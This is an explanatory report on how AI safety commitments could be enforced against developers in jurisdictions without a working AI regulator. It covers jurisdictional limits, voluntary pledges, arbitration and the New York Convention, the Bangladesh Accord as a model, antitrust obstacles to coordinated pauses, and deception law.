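# Enforcing cross-border AI safety commitments where there is no local regulator

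## What has to be enforced, and what is missing when there is no regulator

Cross-border enforcement of AI safety commitments means trying to make AI developers keep their safety promises when they work outside the territory of those who want them kept. A commitment is any stated promise to follow safety rules, whether in a public pledge, a contract, a law or a treaty. The target is the firm, laboratory or person who ought to keep the commitment, and the host state is the state where the target works. The host state is normally responsible for enforcement. The hard cases are those in which the host state cannot or will not act, and another state (the enforcing state) or a coalition of states with common safety rules tries to enforce the commitment from outside.

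Most governments are already in something like this position. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models (models that handle many kinds of task), while the risks reach every country. Their example is sexual imagery of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether its model can produce such images. If it can, people can produce them wherever the model is available. A government elsewhere has to deal with a company it can neither license nor tax.

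An unregulated jurisdiction is one where no authority has both the legal power and the means to enforce AI safety rules. A ministry that can fine developers but employs nobody able to test a model does not meet this standard, and neither does a well-staffed testing institute with no power over the firms whose models it tests.

### What a home regulator does

A regulator sets rules, inspects, orders changes and punishes. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Union, can draw on all four powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Office can demand information from a developer and run its own evaluations. It can also require the developer to reduce a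 risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Developers that breach their duties can be fined.

An enforcer outside the host state has to find a substitute for each job.

| Job | What a home regulator has | What an outside enforcer has to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | A statute that binds every firm on its territory | A contract, or a law that validly covers conduct abroad |
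| Inspecting | A right to enter premises and demand records | Audits the target has agreed to, whistleblowers, tests of the product as sold |
| Ordering changes | Courts and officers who can carry out the order | Pressure on an intermediary, meaning a third party the target depends on, such as a cloud provider or a bank |
| Punishing | Fines collected from local assets, loss of a licence | Loss of customers, supplies or assets held elsewhere |

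Inspection depends most heavily on the goodwill of those being inspected. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that checking compliance with an international agreement would require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and that competition and national security make such access very unlikely. They add that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities, now examine frontier systems before release, but under voluntary arrangements that developers can withdraw from. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators' complaints that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

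### Three powers of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases about that conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by searching an office, seizing servers or arresting a director.

These powers have different geographical limits, which causes much of the difficulty. A state may often make rules for conduct abroad, for instance where the conduct has substantial and foreseeable effects on its territory (the effects principle). Its courts may sometimes try a foreign firm that never appears. But the state may not send its officers into another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, stated in the *Lotus* case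 of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in any form on the territory of another unless a rule permits it. The same judgment left states wide freedom to apply their own laws to persons and acts abroad.

Suppose state A makes it an offence to release a model without first testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. A laboratory in state B releases an untested model, and people in A use it. A may well have the right to apply its statute, and a court in A may find against the laboratory and impose a fine. But A's police cannot enter the laboratory, copy its logs or switch off its servers, and the laboratory's bank in B need not pay. A can enforce its law mainly against the money and people that the laboratory has within A's reach, for example by freezing funds held in A or arresting an executive who lands at one of A's airports.

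Regulators usually get around this limit with the host government's consent. Competition and financial authorities, for example, routinely ask their foreign counterparts to collect documents or question witnesses. In an unregulated jurisdiction, even a willing host government may have no office that can carry out such a request.

### Four kinds of target

How much an outside enforcer has to replace depends on why the host state is not acting.

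Some targets operate in a state with no AI authority. South Africa comes close. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in its law, guidance or strategy directed at general-purpose AI, and the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. South Africa does have courts, police and company law, and no frontier developer has its headquarters there. An enforcer approaching such a state has no counterpart to work with, but may meet little resistance because the government has no AI policy to defend.

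Other host states have rules but do not enforce them, perhaps because they lack staff or because they choose not to. Outside help can fix a staff shortage, but only pressure will change the mind of a state that has chosen not to act. Some rules are easy to neglect because they name no way of detecting a breach, as with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded. Unlike a firm in a state without rules, a firm in one of these states can tell a foreign regulator that the matter belongs to the local authorities, and the host state may well agree.

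A firm may also move to escape rules, and differences between countries' rules give it a reason to. South Korea's threshold for its strictest class of model is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and a model must also meet two further conditions, one on its technical level and one on severity. The EU treats a model trained with computation between the two figures as carrying systemic risk, but the model falls outside the Korean class. Moving an office does not by itself cancel the duties that come with selling in a market, and a firm that leaves usually keeps customers, staff or bank accounts in the state it left. Those ties make it the easiest of the four to reach, at least for a while.

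The hardest case is a state-backed project in a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement. The host government sponsors the project, so nobody can expect it to consent to enforcement. McBride and Thierer argue that global AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, because those states cheat when their security is at stake. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose scarce and bulky components made monitoring feasible, and cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. One refusal is weak evidence that such states will never be bound. Their reasoning explains why such a state would not submit to a treaty, but not whether outsiders could make the project harder to carry out. They concede that training the most advanced systems takes vast money, talent and computing power, though they expect this to change quickly. If a project buys any of these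 abroad, other states can put pressure on its suppliers. Non-parties could also include the United States, the leading host state, if it refuses binding limits on its AI industry, as McBride and Thierer want.

### The commitments that exist, and what follows a breach

The best-known pledge by developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading firms made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, summarises them as covering safety assessments, capability thresholds, release decisions and risk mitigation. Signatories agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and each firm sets its own thresholds. A signatory that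 breaks them risks its reputation, but the text sets no penalty and gives no one a right to inspect.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China organised a parallel pledge for Chinese companies, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment. An industry alliance may be able to embarrass or exclude a member, but it lacks a government's power to fine a company or search its offices.

The United States has also relied on voluntary promises, under administrations that otherwise disagree about AI. In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test the safety and security of their systems before release. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order with its own voluntary framework for frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the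 order as continuing the earlier approach but shifting the emphasis to cybersecurity and national security. The White House Accord, signed by six technology companies, followed in September 2026. Its terms include internal controls and an external auditor, but it has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it that month as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could at least produce evidence of a breach, which the Seoul pledge does not guarantee. California, however, has a state law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

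The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 is more detailed than any of these. It is voluntary and binds only the developers that sign it, but the AI Act applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, so a signatory that breaks the Code weakens its own evidence of compliance. Any fines are imposed under the Act. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only formal harmonised standards can do, and that no such standard yet exists for these models. They also note that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to everyone.

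Researchers disagree about whether the Code will affect models sold outside the EU. One argument that Schwab and colleagues review is that a developer can keep a single model and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, the Code protects people outside the EU as long as its signatories comply. Even then, the Code gives non-EU governments no right to enforce it.

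States have also made promises to one another. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The World Internet Conference describes the organization as a forum for cooperation among governments and mentions no power to inspect developers or punish members. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that it gave the eight jurisdictions in their study that negotiated or signed it no duty aimed at general-purpose models.

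### How common the gap is

A 2026 World Internet Conference study gives a rough measure of what countries have in place. Its researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including the United States and China. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator from S, the highest, down to D. They treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". More than half the countries reach that level for laws and policies, and more than 40 per cent do for independent verification. Five reach it for control over deployment, where an A requires a record of actually suspending, withdrawing or restricting an AI system.

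The indicator closest to this subject covers mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or seven at most, have stable arrangements in this area. To earn an A, a country must, since January 2024, have worked with another country on an AI-related investigation, enforcement or exchange of information, and have issued a ruling or decision concerning a foreign AI provider. It also needs either a channel for cross-border disputes or a check on AI services from abroad.

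That bar is lower than it sounds, because the researchers count decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities. A privacy order against a foreign chatbot can therefore help a country to an A. They check whether an authority issued a decision, not whether the provider obeyed it, so the number of countries that have made a foreign developer change its safety practices could be well below seven. The researchers may also have missed some countries, because a "no" means only that they found no public evidence, and quiet cooperation between agencies leaves little. They chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and only three of the 24 are lower-middle or low-income. The sample probably includes few states with the weakest institutions, so the 30 per cent is not a worldwide estimate.

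Schwab and colleagues studied legal texts rather than records of action. They covered twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI that cover risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and made one record for each relevant section. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that too. They used language models to propose many of the codes, and a researcher checked each against the source.

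They found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil hold more than half of the 85, and ten jurisdictions hold none. Very few of these provisions bind the company that builds a model:

- **Risk assessment.** Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties on providers across the whole economy.
- **Evaluation.** Six of 136 provisions are binding, and two of those reach the developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract contradicts this and says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The Korean statute addresses "AI business operators", a category that takes in developers and deployers alike, so the answer may depend on how one reads it.
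- **Incident reporting.** Three provisions in force bind providers, and all three are EU law.

The mapping also shows who could enforce such duties. About half of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified have enforcement powers, and most of these are older ministries and regulators that have taken on AI. Of the 31 bodies that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, four have such powers, including a Kenyan office that has only been proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have an institute to evaluate models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes. Many of these jurisdictions have both enforcement powers and the technical means to evaluate models, but different bodies hold them.

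These counts cover written provisions, and a country with many of them may enforce none. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU in the comparison. They also left out court rulings, industry pledges and laws that apply to any technology, so a jurisdiction with no binding provision may still have usable law on fraud or negligence. Neither their study nor the World Internet Conference's covers military AI, so both leave out many state-backed projects.

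Guidance can also put more pressure on firms than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. But this pressure depends on the firm wanting something from the state, such as a public contract or permission to trade. A foreign laboratory that needs neither has little reason to follow the guidance.

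## Turning a promise among firms into a duty that can be enforced abroad

A developer in a country with no AI regulator can still owe duties under a contract, and nearly every country has courts that enforce contracts. Private law is also easier to enforce across borders than public law. Courts generally refuse to collect a fine for a foreign government, but more than 170 states have agreed to enforce the decisions of private arbitrators who sat abroad. Firms that want their safety promises to be binding can therefore write them into a contract and name an arbitrator to settle disputes. The Seoul commitments include no such contract or arbitrator, so nobody has a claim against a signatory that breaks them.

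### What the contract has to settle

The parties first decide who may sue. In most legal systems only a party to a contract can enforce it, unless the contract gives that right to a named outsider. If the only parties are competing developers, they may all stay quiet about breaches, because each has something to hide or fears a claim in return. An organisation with no models to sell, such as a testing body, an insurer, a trade union or a foundation, is more likely to bring a case, but it will need money for lawyers as well as the right to sue.

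The firms also choose which country's law governs, and this affects how much a breach can cost. Courts in most American states enforce a sum fixed in advance only if it was a reasonable estimate of the claimant's loss. The loss from an untested model that happened to do no harm is hard to estimate. English courts have been more generous since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court held that a fixed sum is enforceable unless it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

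The parties can agree to take disputes to a national court or an arbitral tribunal. Arbitration usually suits a cross-border agreement better, because more countries will enforce an arbitral award than a foreign court's judgment, and the parties can appoint an arbitrator who understands model testing. They also choose a seat, the country whose courts supervise the arbitration. The main drawbacks are that arbitrators have little power to obtain evidence from outsiders and that hearings are often private.

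The tribunal might order the developer to pay damages, admit an auditor or stop a training run. Damages are the easiest of these to enforce abroad. A judge in the host state may hesitate to supervise a halt in training, and may have nobody who can check that it happened. A contract can avoid this problem by requiring payment for a breach, for example a fixed sum for every week that the developer keeps the auditor out.

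Finally, the parties can require security in advance. The developer might pay a deposit to an escrow agent, a neutral party that releases the money on agreed terms. It might instead buy a bond or standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays when the claimant presents a specified document, such as a certificate of breach from the agreed evaluator. If the bank is in London or Singapore, the claimant can collect without going through the host state's courts.

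The security must be large enough to outweigh what a developer would gain by breaking its promise. Suppose that gain is *G*, the evaluator catches a breach with probability *p*, and the developer then forfeits the security *S*. On money alone, the developer should keep its promise when *pS* is greater than *G*. If early release is worth $100 million and the evaluator catches half of all breaches, the security must exceed $200 million. A frontier developer may value a few months' lead at far more than that, while a small firm might be unable to post even $20 million. Security therefore looks most useful for narrow promises that cost little to keep, such as giving an auditor access.

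### Taking an award to another country

The United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), usually called the New York Convention, requires each member state to recognise arbitral awards made in other states as binding and to enforce them through its own courts.

Suppose a developer in state B, which has no AI authority, agrees to test its models and to arbitrate disputes in Singapore. It releases an untested model, and the tribunal orders it to pay the claimant $20 million. The developer has bank accounts in B and in Ireland, so the claimant takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in either country. The judge does not rehear the case or ask whether the model was dangerous. Unless there is a ground for refusal, the court treats the award as binding, and the claimant can seek payment from the developer's accounts there. For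 this to work in B, the state needs only to be a party to the New York Convention and have a working commercial court.

The Convention lists the grounds for refusal, and an arbitrator's mistake about the facts or the law is not among them. UNCTAD's *Recognition and Enforcement of Arbitral Awards*, a training module from the UN's trade and development body, separates the grounds that the losing party must raise from those that a court may raise itself. The losing party has to prove one of the following:

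- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decides matters that the parties never agreed to arbitrate.
- The tribunal or its procedure departed from the agreement.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it.

A court may also refuse on its own initiative if its national law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. An unwilling host state would probably rely on public policy. Judges in many countries read this ground narrowly, but B's judges make the final decision on enforcement against assets in B, and they could decide that a penalty on a national AI champion violates public policy. Their refusal would not bind the Irish court.

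The Convention helps only against a party that agreed to arbitrate. It also does little against a government project, because property that states use for public purposes is generally immune from seizure. Some members apply the Convention only to commercial disputes, so the safety duty is most likely to be enforceable if it is part of an ordinary commercial contract, such as a licence or a supply agreement.

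### Passing duties down a chain of contracts

A developer deals directly with only some of the people who use its model. A flow-down clause lets the developer reach more of them by requiring each buyer to put the same duty into its own contracts. A cloud provider might require any customer that trains a model above a certain size to run agreed tests, report incidents, and demand the same of anyone it resells capacity to. A distribution deal can include a similar clause for app stores and resellers.

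Model licences already contain clauses that pass duties on to later users. In 2022, the BigScience research project released its BLOOM language model under the BigScience RAIL License, which forbids a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include those restrictions as an enforceable term. Contracts can also pass on duties that begin in a statute. In *United States*, a summary of that country's frontier AI rules, Tam advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

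Each firm in the chain can normally sue only the firm it contracted with. If a reseller in state B ignores a customer's breach, the developer at the top of the chain can at most sue the cloud provider, unless the contracts further down name the developer as a beneficiary. Suspension is the stronger remedy in practice, because a cloud provider can close an account within minutes and it is then up to the customer to sue.

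The chain fails when someone stops checking, or when someone passes on the model without a contract. A person who downloads weights from an unofficial copy may never have accepted the licence, and lawyers disagree on whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the developer may have no claim against that person.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The best-known test of this approach comes from the garment industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Bangladesh had building laws but few inspectors and little enforcement. Within weeks, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with clothing brands that bought from Bangladeshi factories. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory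 safety* reports about 200 signatories, including H&M, Adidas and Primark.

The Accord placed its duties on the brands that signed it, whose offices and assets were mostly in countries with strong courts. The factories did not sign, but the brands passed the duties on to them through purchasing contracts. Each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspection and complete repairs by set deadlines, and had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. If a factory still refused after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

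Independent engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The Accord published their reports and each factory's repair plan, so that workers, buyers and journalists could follow progress. The brands paid for this through annual fees that rose with the volume they bought. A committee of brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, heard disputes first. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and the Accord provided for the award to be enforced in the losing signatory's home courts under the New York Convention.

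The unions used this procedure in 2016, when they began arbitrations against two brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that they brought the claims under the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes the unions' claim that the brands had breached two duties, to make suppliers meet the repair deadlines and to negotiate terms that let the suppliers pay for the work.

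Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. According to IndustriALL, the January settlement provided $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund to support workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, probably a small part of the cost where a building needed major structural work. *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a note by the law firm LALIVE, reports that the two settlements together were to ensure repairs at over 200 factories. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, and the brands had met all the terms by then, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

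Because the brands settled, the tribunal never decided whether they had breached the Accord, and no national court had to enforce an award. The unions also depended on free representation from the law firm Covington & Burling. A claimant without such help might not have been able to sustain the case for two years. The brands also avoided public blame. Freshfields' *update on bangladesh accord and landmark arbitration rulings* explains that the tribunal kept their names confidential and disclosed little about the proceedings.

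The repairs are better evidence that the Accord worked. By its own count, when the original agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed around 85 per cent of the hazards that inspectors first identified, and by 2020 they had fixed more than 90 per cent. These figures count individual hazards, and far fewer factories had finished every repair. Many missed their deadlines. Factories under the Bangladeshi government's own inspection programme progressed much more slowly, but they were often smaller and had no large foreign buyers to help them, so the comparison somewhat overstates the Accord's effect.

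The host state could still interfere. A factory that the Accord had excluded went to court, and Bangladeshi judges ordered the Accord to close its office in Dhaka. Negotiations kept the office open until 2020, when a local body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections.

### How much of this an AI agreement would have

The Accord depended on buyers with leverage. A brand could move its orders to another factory, and a factory that lost all the signatories at once might lose most of its exports. A frontier developer sells to millions of customers, few of which matter to it individually. The closest equivalents to the brands are large business customers and the cloud marketplaces that resell models. They could refuse to buy or resell a model until its developer had passed agreed tests. This would put real pressure on a mid-sized developer that wants foreign customers and is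 based in an unregulated jurisdiction, but much less on Google, which owns its data centres and has its own sales channels.

Publishing inspection results would be harder for AI. Engineers had building codes to work from, and a defect such as a missing fire door remains until someone fixes it. AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark, and a developer can change a model after the test. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability may also help people misuse it, although an evaluator could publish a pass or fail and keep the rest confidential.

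Developers have become slightly more open to outside access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies with access like an employee's. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and that the step requires no coordination among competitors.

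An agreement among developers alone would also have no party like the unions, which represented the people at risk and had the right to bring claims. Its drafters could add such a party and require awards to be published. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a group of lawyers drafted in 2019 with cases like the Accord's in mind, already make publication the default.

### When a joint refusal to deal breaks antitrust law

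The Accord's strongest sanction was for all its members to jointly stop buying from a factory. In the United States, such a sanction can be an illegal boycott. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress manufacturers, wanted to stop other firms from copying its members' designs. The members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules.

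In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to end the boycott. It held that the scheme would be unlawful even if copying were a legal wrong, and it objected that the Guild acted as a private government with its own tribunals. An AI agreement with inspectors, arbitrators and a ban on dealing with outsiders would closely resemble the Guild's scheme.

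A safety purpose does not guarantee a defence against an antitrust claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners, and its members, including gas utilities, refused to supply gas for burners that lacked its seal of approval. The US Supreme Court allowed a suit by a burner manufacturer that alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that the tests followed no objective standard. The Court narrowed the rule in 1985 and now reserves automatic condemnation of boycotts mainly for groups with market power or control over something their competitors need. Leading AI developers and cloud providers may well have both.

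Much depends on who gains when a firm is cut off. The clothing brands did not compete with the factories they dropped and had no obvious interest in seeing one close, but developers that cut off a rival for refusing to sign would stand to take its customers.

An agreement to slow down could violate American antitrust law even if it contains no boycott. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds outright ("per se"), including agreements to limit output, which a promise not to develop or release models resembles. Felstead applies this analysis to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then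 pause work on similar models.

The antitrust risk depends on how laboratories commit to a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that a laboratory that decides entirely by itself to pause probably makes no "contract, combination or conspiracy" under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. A contract in which laboratories promise each other to pause carries the highest risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each laboratory to contract separately with a common auditor, but even then one laboratory's failed test holds back another's products. The terms that make a pause enforceable, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

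Developers cannot count on safety to justify the restraint. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a defence based on catastrophic AI risk, because that risk falls mainly on people who are not party to any transaction. But he thinks a company's lawyers will worry first about years of litigation and triple damages.

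Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit. Besides embedded evaluators, he called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers sued all four companies in California, claiming that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They have yet to prove that any agreement existed, but public statements of support were enough for them to bring a claim without a written contract.

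### Ways round the antitrust problem

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. In reply, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he saw companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption as incumbents seeking protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. By October, however, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

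Few antitrust experts seem to want Congress to create a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of them in November, and almost none were in favour. One panelist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies or a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a firm whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

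In a 2014 statement that serves as a precedent, the DOJ and the FTC assured companies that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this assurance fits exchanges about model vulnerabilities and incidents but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Even if an agency approves an arrangement, private claimants and state governments can still sue, although a court may find the agency's view persuasive. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because firms that obey a law are not conspiring, but he does not expect such a statute soon.

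Firms could instead agree on a standard and have an independent body publish tests that any developer can take, even one that has signed nothing. Each cloud provider or customer would then decide independently whether to require a pass. This avoids the defects alleged in *Radiant Burners* if competitors do not control the tests. However, it lacks the threat that made the Accord so hard to ignore, which was that a firm would lose customers automatically and simultaneously. Holland & Knight warn that existing statutory safe harbours, including one for cooperative research, give only partial protection.

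Lawyers also disagree about how far wording matters. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French news report, cites John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the laboratories hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have presented joint safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument is easier to make for shared testing than for a general slowdown, which has no joint project for the limit to serve.

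American permission would bind only American authorities. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust beyond what the law required, after they had worked together on the technology. A shared standard for firms selling AI in Europe would have to leave every member free to exceed it. Competition law can also make the arbitration clause ineffective. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that the EU's central competition rule counts as public policy, so a European court could refuse to enforce an award based on an illegal boycott.

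### Making a public pledge binding at home

A state can also hold a firm to a promise the firm made to nobody in particular. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, meaning statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertises that it tests whether each of its models can help people make biological weapons, but does not run those tests, the claim may be deceptive even though no law required them.

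Privacy regulators have already used this method across borders. Under the EU–US data-transfer schemes that began in 2000, American companies could volunteer to follow a set of privacy principles. The FTC could take action against a company that publicly claimed to comply but did not, and it has brought dozens of such cases. A similar scheme could let the FTC check companies' public AI safety pledges.

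The pledge has to be specific, since a court is likely to treat "we take safety seriously" as advertising. A firm can also publicly withdraw the promise, after which it is no longer deceiving anyone. For a first offence, the FTC often obtains only an order to stop, with fines if the firm disobeys.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It applies most strictly to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false statements about that compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company of this size. For these firms, much of what the Seoul signatories voluntarily promised to write down is now a legal duty. But each developer still writes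 its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

Other states are adding requirements. Tam reports that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. At the federal level, a pledge may count in a criminal investigation. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's December 2026 guidance cites the White House Accord on the need for strict internal controls. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious programme of controls, but the guidance creates no new legal duties.

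All these laws work best against firms with something to lose in the United States. In 2006 Congress extended the FTC's powers over deception to cover foreign conduct that foreseeably injures people in the United States. California can sue a foreign developer that does enough business there. But a laboratory with no staff, customers or money in the United States can ignore a judgment, and courts in its own country will probably not enforce a fine. If it has not signed a contract, an arbitrator has no power over it either.

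## When a state's law may reach conduct abroad

A country's statutes can bind a laboratory that has signed no contract and does no business there, but the legislature needs a ground that international law accepts. The *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018) describes this requirement as a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, wrote the Restatement. It is not law, though American courts often follow it. A valid ground gives the state the power to make rules for the conduct (jurisdiction to prescribe), but not the power to enforce them.

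### The accepted grounds

| Ground | Test | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the conduct takes place in the state, including its completion there | An agent run from state B deletes files on a server in state A |
| Nationality | The person or company is a national of the state | A forbids its citizens to train untested models anywhere, and one of them does so in B |
| Protection of vital state interests | Foreigners abroad direct their conduct against the state's security or a few core functions | A group in B uses a model to forge A's passports |
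| Universality | The act is on a short list of crimes that every state may punish, such as piracy and genocide | A company in B knowingly supplies a targeting model to forces committing genocide |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial and foreseeable effects in the state | A developer in B releases a model without safeguards, and fraud losses in A rise sharply |

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. If someone fires a gun across a border and kills a person on the other side, both states can try the killer. The effects principle goes further, because it requires only that the consequences occur in the regulating state. The two principles are hard to separate when software is involved. If a command sent from state B deletes a file in state A, the deletion looks like an act completed in A, while the business that the file's owner then loses is an effect.

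A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated, so a laboratory can change its nationality by reincorporating, more easily than its staff can change theirs. Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim is their national, mostly for terrorism and other serious violence.

The protective ground applies even if no harm has happened. For example, a state can punish foreigners who print its banknotes abroad before any of the notes circulate. But the ground covers only a short list of accepted offences, mainly espionage, forgery of currency or official documents, and attacks on the state's security. If a government added unsafe AI to the list on its own, other states would object. No AI safety offence is among the universal crimes either, and adding one would require most states to agree.

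Several states may have valid grounds over the same conduct, and international law has no settled order of priority among them.

### How courts developed the effects principle

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. The officer was on watch when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, killing eight people aboard. Turkey arrested and convicted him after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies could try its officers. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, so the offence had produced its effects in Turkey. States later reversed the result for collisions by treaty, but lawyers still cite the reasoning.

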